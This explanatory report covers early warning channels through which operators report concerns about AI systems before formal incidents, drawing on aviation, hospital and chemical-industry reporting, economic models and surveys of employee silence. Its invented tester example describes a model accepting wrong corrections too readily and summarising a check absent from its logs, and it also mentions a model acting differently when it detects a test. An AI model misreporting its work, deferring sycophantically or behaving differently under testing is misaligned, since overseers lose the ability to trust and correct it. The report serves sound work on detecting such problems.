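# Early Warning Channels for Concerns About AI Systems: Collecting Frontline Reports Before Formal Incidents

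## What an early warning channel is and what it collects

An early warning channel is a standing way for people who work with a system to report that something seems wrong before it counts as an incident. American aviation has had one since 1975, and railways, hospitals and chemical plants have built their own. The practice is much newer in artificial intelligence (AI). AI channels are intended for operators, meaning anyone who runs, supervises, tests or works with an AI system day to day, including contract testers and ward nurses as well as engineers.

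In an invented example, a tester at an AI company has spent months with one model and receives a new version on Monday. By Wednesday she thinks it feels different. Its answers are as good as before, but it accepts her corrections faster than the old version did, and once it accepted a correction that was wrong. A summary of its own work also mentions a check that she cannot find in the logs. Nobody has been harmed, no test has failed, and she could not prove that anything has changed. No incident rule would require her or her employer to tell anyone. She has a concern, which is an observation or suspicion that something is wrong, reported when nothing has been proven and nobody has been harmed.

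### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) offers terms for what a concern might be about, arranged as a lifecycle. It begins with a hazard, which is something about a system's condition or abilities that makes harm possible, such as a model's skill at writing attack code. When a company releases that model to the public, the result is a situation, meaning that the hazard is now in an environment where it could do damage. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, usually because of something outside the system's control. The paper's example is a political deepfake that a model generates and social media platforms remove before it spreads. An event that does cause harm is a harm event.

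In their scheme, hazards and situations are "issues", and near misses and harm events are "incidents". An incident leaves a trace that somebody may find, but an issue that has not yet led to even a near miss comes to light only through other methods, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or, much less systematically, an operator's unease.

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a system state that will lead to a loss if it coincides with the worst environmental conditions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this definition to AI. Designers can work to keep a system out of such a state, even though they control few of the conditions around it. Similarly, an operator can usefully report a hazardous state without having to predict the accident.

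A concern does not belong to a fixed stage of this lifecycle. It reflects what someone has seen and thinks, and it may point to a hazard, a near miss or nothing. The tester may have found a real change in how the model treats evidence, or a harmless change of tone.

A formal incident is an event that meets a threshold in a law or company policy and triggers set duties. Lawmakers have mostly set that threshold at the point where harm has already occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. The European Union's AI Act covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment, with notification deadlines of 2 to 15 days. It excludes near misses. California's law also covers one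 kind of deception by a model, even if it hurts no one.

In medicine, at least, most of the incidents an organisation could learn from fall below such thresholds. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harm event. The hospital study implies a ratio of only between four and five to one, and part of the gap presumably comes from differences in what people count. Nobody has a comparable ratio for AI, but early reports are worth collecting as long as near misses are much more common than disasters, which seems safe to assume.

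### Seven choices in the design of a channel

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and healthcare, and broke the design of a reporting system down into seven dimensions. An early warning channel is a reporting system that combines certain choices on those dimensions.

| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim's framework | Usual choice for an early warning channel |
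|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Operators report to their employer or to a neutral outside body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Mainly safety, though an operator often cannot tell |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Everything short of a harm event |
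| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, sometimes anonymous |
| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing and non-punitive investigation |

The choice of goal constrains most of the other design choices. According to Wei and Heim, few systems pursue both learning and accountability because the two goals require conflicting designs. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer the evidence for it. Wei and Heim also coded 30 articles on AI incident reporting, which they found in a search run in 2023 and early 2024. Only three articles addressed all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss the anonymity of reporters, and 14 did not discuss what happens after a report arrives.

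### The path of a report

A concern goes through roughly eight stages. An operator notices something, interprets it, decides to speak and submits a report. The recipient then carries out triage (sorting by urgency and likely importance), investigates, changes something and gives feedback. Safety researchers have long divided the process this way. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites to set out a seven-stage framework that a site can use to look for weak stages in its own programme. Weak stages matter because losses compound from one stage to the next. If each of eight stages hypothetically let through 80% of concerns, about one in six would reach the end.

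Some AI failures are hard to notice, such as a model becoming slightly too agreeable. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures in deployed AI look plausible, are spread across several components, and become part of routine before anyone recognises a hazard. People who have accepted many good answers check the next one less carefully. The paper is a perspective article and does not estimate how common this is. People still catch many problems that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those failures were already under way, and the share of fainter signals that people report is unknown.

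**Interpreting** the oddity means deciding whether it is the kind of thing one reports. Chemical workers have guidance on this. The CCPS safety bulletin *Near-misses predict future incidents* (2026) lists as near misses an out-of-date operating procedure, an instrument out of calibration, gaps in an inspection report, and a pallet of raw materials left on the dock for several days. Wei and Heim would call some of these hazards, since nothing has happened yet. The bulletin's looser usage suits its readers, who do not have to sort hazards from events before reporting them. People who find faults in AI systems have less guidance. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that researchers who identify a flaw often do not know what to report or where to send it.

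Wei and Heim write that a primary reason people don't report concerns is fear of being identified, and of possible reprisals or damage to their reputation. Another is uncertainty about legal liability. When someone decides not to report a concern, there is no record of it, so the recipient cannot count it.

Detail is lost between observing a problem and submitting a report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports, and Wei and Heim note that a burdensome form discourages people from filing. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, then built one that classifies the flaw early and adapts its later questions to the answer. The most useful things for a tester to include are probably the transcript and the exact model version, since neither may be recoverable a month later.

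**Triage.** A channel that welcomes vague concerns will receive many, and Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm it. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard classification for AI incidents, which makes triage hard to compare across companies. Vague reports are likely to get less attention than concrete ones. The chemical bulletin sensibly advises that someone must collect a near miss and analyse it for trends, even if it may not need an investigation. One tester's unease is weak evidence about a model, but the evidence is much stronger when five testers who have not spoken to each other report the same unease. A recipient who closes each report on its own will miss that pattern.

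**Investigation.** Investigators can also draw the wrong lesson. Dobbe takes up Leveson's view that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, and that hindsight draws attention to what the person did wrong. In another invented case, a nurse reports that she overrides an AI system's alert thirty times a week. An investigator who records this as a failure to follow protocol would address the nurse's behavior without changing the alert.

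*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk (2026)* describes an AI laboratory where employees report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform and staff decide how intensively to investigate. They can respond by reversing the consequences, patching security or monitoring, updating the training process, passing the case to researchers or informing the public. These responses differ greatly in how far they address the cause. Patching a monitor may be quicker than changing the training process, but it can leave in place the condition that the employee noticed.

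Feedback means telling reporters, and others who could use the lesson, what the recipient did about a report. Longpre and colleagues find that groups that receive reports of AI flaws rarely share them with other stakeholders. A second company may then have to discover the same flaw itself. A reporter who hears nothing cannot tell whether her concern was mistaken or nobody read it.

### Open, confidential and anonymous reports

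The term for a reporting system depends on who knows the reporter's identity. In an open system, everyone who receives a report knows who sent it. Any of them can ask the reporter follow-up questions, judge her expertise, or retaliate against her. The laboratory's chat platform is probably close to an open system, since workplace messages normally show the sender's name.

A confidential report goes to a recipient who knows, or can learn, the sender's name and keeps it from others, so the arrangement depends on the sender's trust in that recipient. The recipient can call the sender, ask which prompts she used, check whether two reports describe the same episode, and tell her the outcome. The recipient removes anything that would identify her before sharing the lesson more widely.

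With an anonymous report, even the recipient does not know who sent it, so the sender does not have to trust the recipient to be discreet. However, Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up difficult or impossible. This matters most for the vaguest concerns, because a report that "the new version feels different" is close to useless until somebody asks the sender what she means. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that people still worry about being identified in anonymous systems, and on a small testing team the details of a report may be enough to identify its author.

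Distinguishing "de-identified" reports from anonymous ones is useful for an early warning channel, although Wei and Heim treat the two terms as synonyms. If the recipient removes the reporter's name only after a follow-up conversation, the report was confidential when it arrived, and the recipient has had the chance to ask questions.

### Three things it is not

Mandatory incident reporting places a duty on an organisation. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, it means formally notifying a designated government body of events that qualify. An early warning channel instead lets individuals report voluntarily, and their concerns don't have to meet a threshold. Mandatory reporting is still patchy. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wei and Heim count four jurisdictions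 that had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. Eight of the twenty compared in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) impose no duty to report serious incidents that such AI causes. Each existing duty covers what is within one actor's control, and none requires anyone to pool reports across providers. Some events also fall outside the legal definitions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), American state laws did not capture an event involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the industry had no formal process either.

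Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Wei and Heim exclude it from their study because whistleblowing systems often exist to promote legal compliance and mostly collect other kinds of information. The laboratory with the chat platform has a separate channel for anonymous reports of noncompliance. The tester isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and she would probably not use a misconduct hotline even if it were her only option. But the boundary would move if managers learned of a serious danger and hid it, because her concern about a model would then become a complaint about them.

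Public incident databases are the third source of confusion. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose definition of an incident includes alleged "near harm". It accepts submissions from the public, whereas the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, searches news media for reports of harm. Wei and Heim find that independent databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the information needed for safety learning. Reliance on media coverage is a deeper problem for early warning, because a journalist has to hear of an event and think it worth a story, and by then harm has usually occurred. The tester's experience on Wednesday would never be covered.

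Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, made this objection in 2023, arguing that the media were the primary source of information on AI incidents and that cataloguing their reports does not prevent incidents. Shrishak proposed incentives for developers, designers and deployers to report near misses and share what they learned through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system modelled on aviation's. That system would start collecting reports once something had almost gone wrong. A channel for concerns has to start earlier, so it will take in more noise.

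### What evidence there is

Three years later, Sidhu and colleagues still find no widely adopted near-miss surveillance system for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses public information to rate 24 countries and finds that six had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing as of 31 August 2026. That indicator combines the two activities, so it does not show how many of the six have arrangements for near misses. It also does not measure whether anyone uses the arrangements.

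Evidence on how well early warning channels work therefore has to come from several places. Economic and organisational theory predicts how people will respond to a channel's rules. Surveys and experiments test who speaks up and under what conditions, often with hypothetical cases or in other professions. Aviation, rail and hospitals have long records of how many reports they received, but people in those workplaces mostly agree on what a failure looks like. Case histories of AI failures show that somebody sometimes knew beforehand, but people write them because a failure happened, so warnings that were not followed by a failure go unrecorded. Public material on AI channels is mostly rules and descriptions of procedure. Few channels have published how many reports they receive, how many led to a change, or what happened to the people who sent them. Without such figures, a low number of reports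 could mean that a laboratory has few problems or that its staff do not trust the channel.

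## Theory: how a channel's rules shape what people report

An operator who notices something odd has to decide whether a report is worth the trouble and the risk. Economists often treat a decision of this kind as a comparison of expected gains and losses. In a simple version, a person reports a concern if

*pB > k + qL*

where *p* is the chance that the report changes something, *B* is what that change is worth to the reporter, *k* is the effort of reporting, *q* is the chance that someone identifies and punishes her, and *L* is what she would then lose.

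For the tester whose new model version felt different, suppose that *p* = 0.2, *B* = 100, *k* = 5 and *L* = 100. (The numbers in this and the later worked examples are illustrative.) Her expected gain from reporting is 20. If *q* is 0.3, her expected cost is 5 + 30 = 35 and she stays silent. If *q* is 0.05, her expected cost is 5 + 5 = 10 and she reports, even though her suspicion is no stronger.

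The table starts from the silent case and changes one term at a time.

| Term | Design features that move it | Value at which the silent tester would report |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of change | Feedback; recipients with authority to act | Above 0.35 |
| *B*, value of the change | Rewards; otherwise mostly outside the channel's control | Above 175 |
| *k*, effort | Short forms; help with writing the report | None: even zero effort is not enough |
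| *q*, chance of punishment | Confidentiality; anonymity; separation from discipline | Below 0.15 |
| *L*, size of the loss | Immunity; limits on penalties; protection of jobs | Below 50 |

A shorter form would not persuade this tester to report, because the risk of punishment alone outweighs what she expects to gain. A company that redesigns the web page because its channel receives few reports may not be addressing what deters people from reporting.

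People who have built reporting systems recommend features that closely match these terms. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) cites advice from O'Leary and Chappell, whom he credits with two successful aviation systems. They recommend hiding the reporter's identity, separating the department that collects reports from anyone who can impose discipline, giving rapid and useful feedback, and making reports easy to file. Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, considers trust more important than any of these. Trust matters because people act on their own estimate of *q*. If staff believe that *q* is 0.3, they stay silent even when their manager would never punish anyone. Some surveys also lower *q* by adding random noise to answers, so that no single answer proves what its sender saw.

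In a game-theoretic model by Ferrara and Ripepi (2025), an employee chooses whether to report wrongdoing and the organisation chooses whether to retaliate. The employee reports only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm from retaliation. The organisation refrains from retaliating only if the report makes wrongdoing seem likely enough. An employee who reports a vague concern therefore has little protection if the report is unconvincing.

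Vague concerns also have a low *p*. If the tester gives her suspicion a 20% chance of being right, and the company would act on half of the correct reports, *p* is only 0.1. Her expected gain falls to 10, which only equals her cost even in the safer case. A shorter form would help here, because any saving in effort would bring her cost below her expected gain. She may also undervalue the change itself, since most of the benefit of catching a dangerous model goes to people she will never meet.

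The inequality treats hope and fear as amounts that offset each other, and there is some evidence against this. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, conclude from a meta-analysis that speaking up and staying silent are independent behaviours. Perceived impact is more strongly related to speaking up, and psychological safety (the belief that one can speak without reprisal) to silence. Reassurance may therefore stop people from withholding concerns without leading them to volunteer many. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, which summarises work by the management scholar Morrison, adds that people often stay silent without weighing the risks. Fear cuts their deliberation short, and they bring assumptions about the danger of speaking up in a hierarchy to each new manager, however approachable. The inequality is probably a better guide to whether a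 rule encourages or discourages reporting than to how quickly people respond.

### Why report counts mislead

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. If a site has 200 events and its staff report 10% of them, it receives 20 reports. If it then cuts events to 100 and gains enough trust that staff report 40%, it receives 40. The count has doubled even though the site has become safer. A manager whose bonus depended on fewer reports could earn it by making staff afraid to report.

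Real reporting rates vary by far more than this. Hospital incident systems received reports of only 2 to 3% of major errors, according to an estimate that the physician Lucian Leape gave to the US Congress and that Marx (2001) repeats in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that airlines and others reported 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A bird strike often leaves a mark on the aircraft and is rarely anyone's fault, which presumably explains part of the gap. If a hospital's reporting rate rose from 2.5% to 5%, its reports would double with no increase in errors.

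Both estimates depend on knowing roughly how many events took place. An AI company could make a similar estimate by planting known faults in a test model and counting how many its testers report. Without such an estimate, even the mix of reports is hard to interpret, because research also cited by Wei and Heim found that a lack of confidentiality skewed the types of incident people reported.

### Heinrich's ratio

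Herbert Heinrich studied the cost of industrial accidents, working with around 1,500 organisations. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded in 1931 that each major injury came with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents in which nobody was hurt. Those 300 were unintended events that damaged plant, equipment or materials. Advocates of near-miss reporting often cite the figure as 300 near misses for every injury. However, some later versions of Heinrich's triangle add near misses as a further, larger layer, and his 300 accidents correspond to 30 injuries of all kinds, a ratio of only ten to one.

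The number appears in AI policy writing without these details. Wei and Heim cite a figure of up to 300 near misses per harm event, which comes from a 2001 source and probably derives from Heinrich's. But this version counts near misses instead of property damage, and any harm instead of major injury. Wei and Heim conclude only that if AI incidents occur in proportions like those in healthcare or other industries, AI near misses may be similarly valuable.

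The original ratio is weak evidence even for factories. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports two objections from Fred Manuele, who wrote a book on Heinrich's claims. He says that Heinrich revised the ratio in later editions without explaining why, and that nobody can check Heinrich's original files because they no longer exist. INCLEAN's *Heinrich’s theory of accident causation* reports that a later researcher, Frank Bird, found different proportions, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every major injury.

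A wrong number would matter little if the idea behind it were sound. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which uses data from more than 25,000 workplaces, separates the triangle's claim that lesser events outnumber serious ones in a triangular pattern from its claim that small and large events have similar causes. A reporting channel depends much more on the claim about causes. If it holds, fixing the sources of small failures also prevents disasters. Wei and Heim cite a study in support of the view that fewer near misses can mean fewer harm events. But James Howe, a former union safety official quoted in Safety+Health, thinks the triangle has misled companies into believing that working on minor incidents will make major ones go away.

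For AI, Howe's worry is reasonable. A thousand reports of invented citations may reveal almost nothing about whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. One remedy is to rank near misses by how bad they could have been, as the software vendor Wolters Kluwer recommends in *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, based on a Campbell Institute white paper. Leveson's more fundamental objection, as Dobbe presents it, is that complex systems of people and software are not regular and random enough to study purely statistically, so a stable ratio may not exist. A stable ratio seems especially unlikely for an AI product whose developer replaces the underlying model several times a year.

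Reason makes a case for collecting near misses that holds whether there are 300 of them for each accident or four. When he wrote, the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation had stayed at about one per million departures for 25 years. At that rate, year-to-year changes are mostly noise. Near misses are valuable because an airline that learned only from crashes would have almost nothing to learn from. The same reasoning applies to the most serious AI failures, provided that investigators look for near misses with the same causes as those failures.

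### Triage and the height of the bar

Even when staff trust a channel, its reviewers have to find the few serious hazards among many harmless oddities. Suppose 1,000 concerns arrive and 20 of them point to serious hazards. Reviewers flag 90% of the serious concerns and 10% of the rest, so they flag 18 serious concerns and 98 false alarms, and miss two serious ones. Fewer than one in six of the 116 flagged concerns is serious, although the reviewers are right 90% of the time. Investigators who don't expect this may conclude that staff are raising needless alarms.

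Flooding makes this worse. If the channel also attracts 4,000 product complaints, the same reviewers flag 18 real hazards and 498 false alarms. A team with time for 116 investigations, choosing at random among the flagged cases, would reach about four of the real hazards. Reporters would also notice the backlog. In the earlier example, with *q* at 0.05, the tester reports only while *p* stays above 0.1. A backlog that pushes *p* below that level deters her as effectively as a threat would, and it deters people with good information along with everyone else.

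A company could respond by demanding more evidence before accepting a concern, but this can also keep out real hazards. Suppose a stricter rule cuts the intake to 200 reports, including 10 of the 20 serious hazards. Reviewers now flag nine real hazards and 19 false alarms. About a third of the flagged cases are real, roughly twice the earlier share, but half of the serious hazards never reach the channel. A company that judges its channel by the share of reports that prove correct would count this as an improvement.

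Wei and Heim list several ways to define what is reportable: accept any possible issue, publish a list of reportable types, or set thresholds by outcome, system behaviour or breach of procedure. They consider it unclear which suits AI. Vague wording can also help reluctant reporters avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers exploited unclear rules about which defect documents they had to give the highway safety regulator. The companies denied that problems were safety-related, and in one case a manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the issues the regulator had identified.

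For early warnings, it is probably better to accept reports readily and put effort into sorting them. Corroboration is a powerful way to sort. If a second reviewer with the same error rates independently examined the 116 flagged concerns, about 16 real hazards and 10 false alarms would remain. Independent reports from two operators can have a similar effect, unless both operators share a blind spot.

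Even a recipient with unlimited staff may do better not to investigate every report. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) examines how regulators should respond to tip-offs about wrongdoing. The best policy in the model depends on what motivates whistleblowers, but it generally involves neither maximum penalties nor routine pursuit of every tip, even when pursuit is free.

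### Learning and punishment

Any report that people could learn from could also lead to disciplinary action, which raises *q* for everyone considering whether to report. This is the basic argument for immunity. Marx, a safety consultant, shows that punishment also changes what reports contain.

In one of Marx's scenarios, a hospital worker draws blood early in the morning from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. The rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside, but she turns off the lights and labels them at the nurses' station, where she mistakes a nurse's unlabelled tube for one of her own. The wrong blood sample goes to the laboratory, and the patient has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. Marx suggests that if the worker had known she could be disciplined for deliberately breaking procedure, she might have said that she followed the rules and had no idea how the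 mix-up happened. Her report would then have left out that she labelled the tubes away from the bedside, which the hospital needed to know to prevent a repeat.

An immunity that covered only inadvertent mistakes would not have protected her. American aviation's immunity rules have this limit. Marx calls the scheme rational, but he also shows that it gives up the reports a safety department most needs. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy. Most of these violations were habits that had developed among the workforce without anyone realising how much risk they added.

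The main objection to cancelling penalties for reported mistakes is moral hazard, because people then have less reason to avoid mistakes. Marx quotes the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal law, which holds that the threat of punishment gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting", even where the harm would be inadvertent. He answers that aviation and industrial safety programmes greatly reduced adverse events once they rewarded safe behaviour and let people admit errors. This evidence is encouraging, but it cannot separate the effect of leniency from that of other improvements those industries made in the same years.

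Evidence also suggests that accountability changes how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that require firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws cut consumers' identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because firms became less careless once they had to report. The study also found that firms read their duties narrowly. Where a law exempted encrypted data, they did not report breaches in which thieves had taken the encryption key as well.

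Moral hazard matters more when people report their own conduct than when they report something they noticed. The tester who thinks a model has changed has no reason to become careless because she is protected from reprisal. But if an engineer reports that he switched off a monitor to finish a training run, immunity would excuse his own act. Much of the literature on immunity comes from hospitals and aviation, where people often report their own errors. Many AI concerns do not involve the reporter's own conduct, so protection is easier to justify for them than it was in those fields.

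Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for learning and for accountability. They note that a body with no power to punish may win trust more easily, and that regulators sometimes have a reason not to ask for reports at all, because the reports could make them look bad. But separating the two systems does not settle what the learning channel should do when a report shows that someone knowingly endangered others.

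### Just culture

The standard response to both immunity and moral hazard is a just culture, a policy that excuses honest error but punishes recklessness. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes it as a shared understanding of where to draw the line between blameless and blameworthy actions. In his 1998 paper he rejects a general amnesty as neither feasible nor desirable. Frontline workers usually know who habitually bends the rules and face the most danger from them, so managers who tolerate these people lose credibility. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, gives a similar reason in its guidance on safety reporting.

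Reason borrows an example from Marx to show where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct might fall. Two technicians inspecting aircraft at night each miss a crack in the fuselage. One had wheeled out a work stand and set up bright lights, as the airline's policy required. The other had walked underneath with a flashlight, about two metres from the rivets. The error and the danger were identical, but only the technician with the flashlight had chosen a method that made a miss more likely.

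Marx compares three bases for discipline:

- **Outcome.** A Dallas hospital scored medication errors by points, and a total above 55 exposed a nurse to dismissal. A patient's death added 70 points and a harmless result added 5. By Marx's reckoning, an intoxicated nurse who was lucky could score 10 to 20, while a well-meaning nurse whose patient died could reach the 80s or 90s.
- **Rules.** Discipline for deliberate violations is simple to administer, but it punishes the worker who breaks a bad rule to save a patient, and it discourages reports about unsafe habits.
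- **Risk.** Discipline applies to people who consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Marx favours this basis, since punishment can deter a choice but has little effect on a slip.

Negligence is the hard case, because the person should have seen the risk but did not. Marx found that most corporate systems punished it, and he leaned towards letting negligent employees report safely. In a later interview with PSNet, a patient safety site, he classed shortcuts that increase risk as "at-risk behavior."

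In a foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, Reason estimated that aviation organisations judge only around 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. In principle the other 90% are safe to report, but only if people can tell in advance which group their own actions fall into. An employee who cannot tell might set *q* at 0.1. With the earlier numbers she would still report, at a cost of 15 against a gain of 20. If she could lose her career, and *L* were 200, the cost would be 25 and she would keep quiet.

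Sidney Dekker, a safety scholar, objects to basing a just culture on punishment at all. His book chapter *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* describes the popular model as based on shades of retribution. The restorative alternative in Dekker's (2024) checklist starts with who has been hurt and what they need. Its goals include helping the person involved cope with guilt and return to work, and addressing the systemic causes of the harm. This approach should lower *L*, because a person who expects to keep her job has less to lose by admitting a mistake. It is less obviously useful for dealing with Reason's habitual rule-bender, whose colleagues may want him gone.

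Dekker and Breakey (2016), in *'Just culture'*, add procedural justice to the requirements, which may be the hardest part to transfer to AI. The two technicians are easy to tell apart because the airline had a policy on stands and lights. AI testing has fewer settled routines for judging whether someone was careful, and few independent people to do the judging. Wei and Heim point out that labour unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes but barely exist in the AI industry.

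### Smaller penalties and larger rewards

Economic theory offers a way to encourage reports without abandoning deterrence. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches only some offenders.

Suppose a regulator detects 10% of violations and fines each one 1,000, so a violator expects to pay 100. The regulator then offers a fine of 99 to anyone who reports a violation before it is detected. Reporting is slightly cheaper than hiding, so violators report. But a company deciding how careful to be still expects to pay about 100 for a violation, so its incentive to take care hardly changes. The regulator saves the cost of detecting violators who report, and they pay 99 for certain instead of risking a fine of 1,000.

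This answers the moral hazard objection where detection is fairly likely, but the hazards that an early warning channel is meant to find are often very unlikely to be detected. If the regulator would discover only 1% of them, the expected fine is 10, and the discounted fine must be lower still. Under the theory, the best policy is then something close to immunity, which gives up little deterrence because there was little to begin with. A company that reports may also face lawsuits and bad publicity, which a discount on the fine does not reduce and which safe-harbour proposals for AI have to address.

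A reward makes a report worth more to the person who files it. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, survey the economic research and find that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but can have unwanted side effects. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes one such effect in a model by Zheng and Nan. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside. Moderate rewards work as intended, but very large ones make an outside report so likely that the manager keeps the defect secret, and fewer reports result.

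Iwasaki (2025) also finds that larger external rewards can increase internal reporting over some ranges and reduce it over others. Internal reports can stop harm before it happens, whereas external whistleblowing works through the threat of sanctions. These results are theoretical, but if managers at an AI company restricted access to training logs because they feared employees would report externally for a reward, the internal channel would lose the people most able to notice a problem.

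### Information escrows

Some people would report if they knew they were not alone. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a mechanism for them, with sexual harassment at universities as the main example. A victim deposits her complaint with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it private and forwards it only if at least one other person deposits a complaint about the same harasser.

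The escrow reduces the disadvantage of being the first accuser, who has only her word against his. It also helps people who doubt their own judgement. A student who is unsure whether a professor's lingering hug was wrong may feel surer on learning that others objected to the same behaviour. The tester who cannot tell whether her model has changed has a similar doubt. Depositors don't know whether anyone reported before them, so matching details in their accounts are strong evidence, provided that the depositors have not colluded. With an open complaint, investigators have to consider whether later complainants copied the first.

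Ayres and Unkovic simulated the effect of an escrow using parameters drawn from informal conversations with professors and students. Without an escrow, each victim had a 10% chance of making an initial complaint, and a silent victim had a 20% chance of joining someone else's. With an escrow, 5% of those who would have complained openly used it instead, as did 15% of those who would have stayed silent. The average chance that a harasser faced investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. For harassers with four victims it rose from 34.4% to 40.7%, but for those with one victim it fell from 10% to 9.5%, because some lone complaints went into the escrow and were never released. A deposit had, on average, a 74% chance of never being matched. They would therefore let depositors convert a complaint into an open one at any time.

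The right threshold for the number of matching complaints depends on how often complaints coincide by chance. For adverse drug reactions, Ayres and Unkovic suggest a threshold of perhaps about 10,000 reports. The US drug regulator had received that many about the diabetes medicine Avandia when doctors began to publicise their concerns.

Escrow suits AI concerns less well than harassment complaints. A harassment escrow can match complaints by the name of the accused, but two testers may describe the same change in a model in quite different words. Someone with technical judgement would have to read the deposits, which is a bigger job than the largely clerical role Ayres and Unkovic give the intermediary. Delay is also more dangerous, because if only one person has access to a model before its release, no second report can arrive in time and a serious warning would sit unread. An AI channel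 could avoid most of these problems by passing on the substance of each concern at once and withholding only the reporter's name until someone else reports the same thing.

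## Surveys and experiments on speaking up

The theory predicts that people will often keep a concern to themselves. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. About half felt comfortable speaking up in general. Roughly a quarter could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects, and most of that group would discuss a particular task but not a wider organisational problem.

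The 85% figure comes from volunteers in four part-time MBA classes at one university, so it is not an estimate for the whole workforce. The researchers told the volunteers beforehand what the study was about and entered them in a raffle for a restaurant voucher. They counted anyone who had stayed silent even once. The interviews are more useful for learning what people withheld and why.

The most common issue people felt unable to raise was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with the organisation's processes or performance, including ideas for improving them (35%). A man at a non-profit told the interviewers, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don’t say anything". A concern about an AI model can easily be of both kinds, since a tester who doubts the new version is also doubting the work of whoever trained it.

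Interviewees could give several reasons for staying silent. The table pairs each of their five main fears with channel features that might ease it.

| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees | Channel feature that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% | Keeping the reporter's name from colleagues |
| Damaging working relationships | 27.5% | Keeping the reporter's name from colleagues |
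| Nothing would change | 25% | Feedback; recipients with authority to act |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | Non-punitive rules; legal protection |
| Harming someone else | 20% | Investigations that look for causes before culprits |

Formal punishment comes fourth. Milliken and colleagues speculate that the milder-sounding fears matter so much because someone known as a troublemaker loses the trust of colleagues. They leave her out of discussions and become slower to help her, which harms her work and then her career. All of this can happen without a manager punishing her, so a promise not to discipline people who report concerns does little to ease the two most common fears.

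Some people inside AI companies also expect reporting concerns to hurt them. *Call on AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the field, quotes an insider who thought that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another insider did not know the company's procedure well and felt uncomfortable asking about it. A channel will get few reports if people cannot ask about it without drawing attention to themselves, regardless of the protections in its rules.

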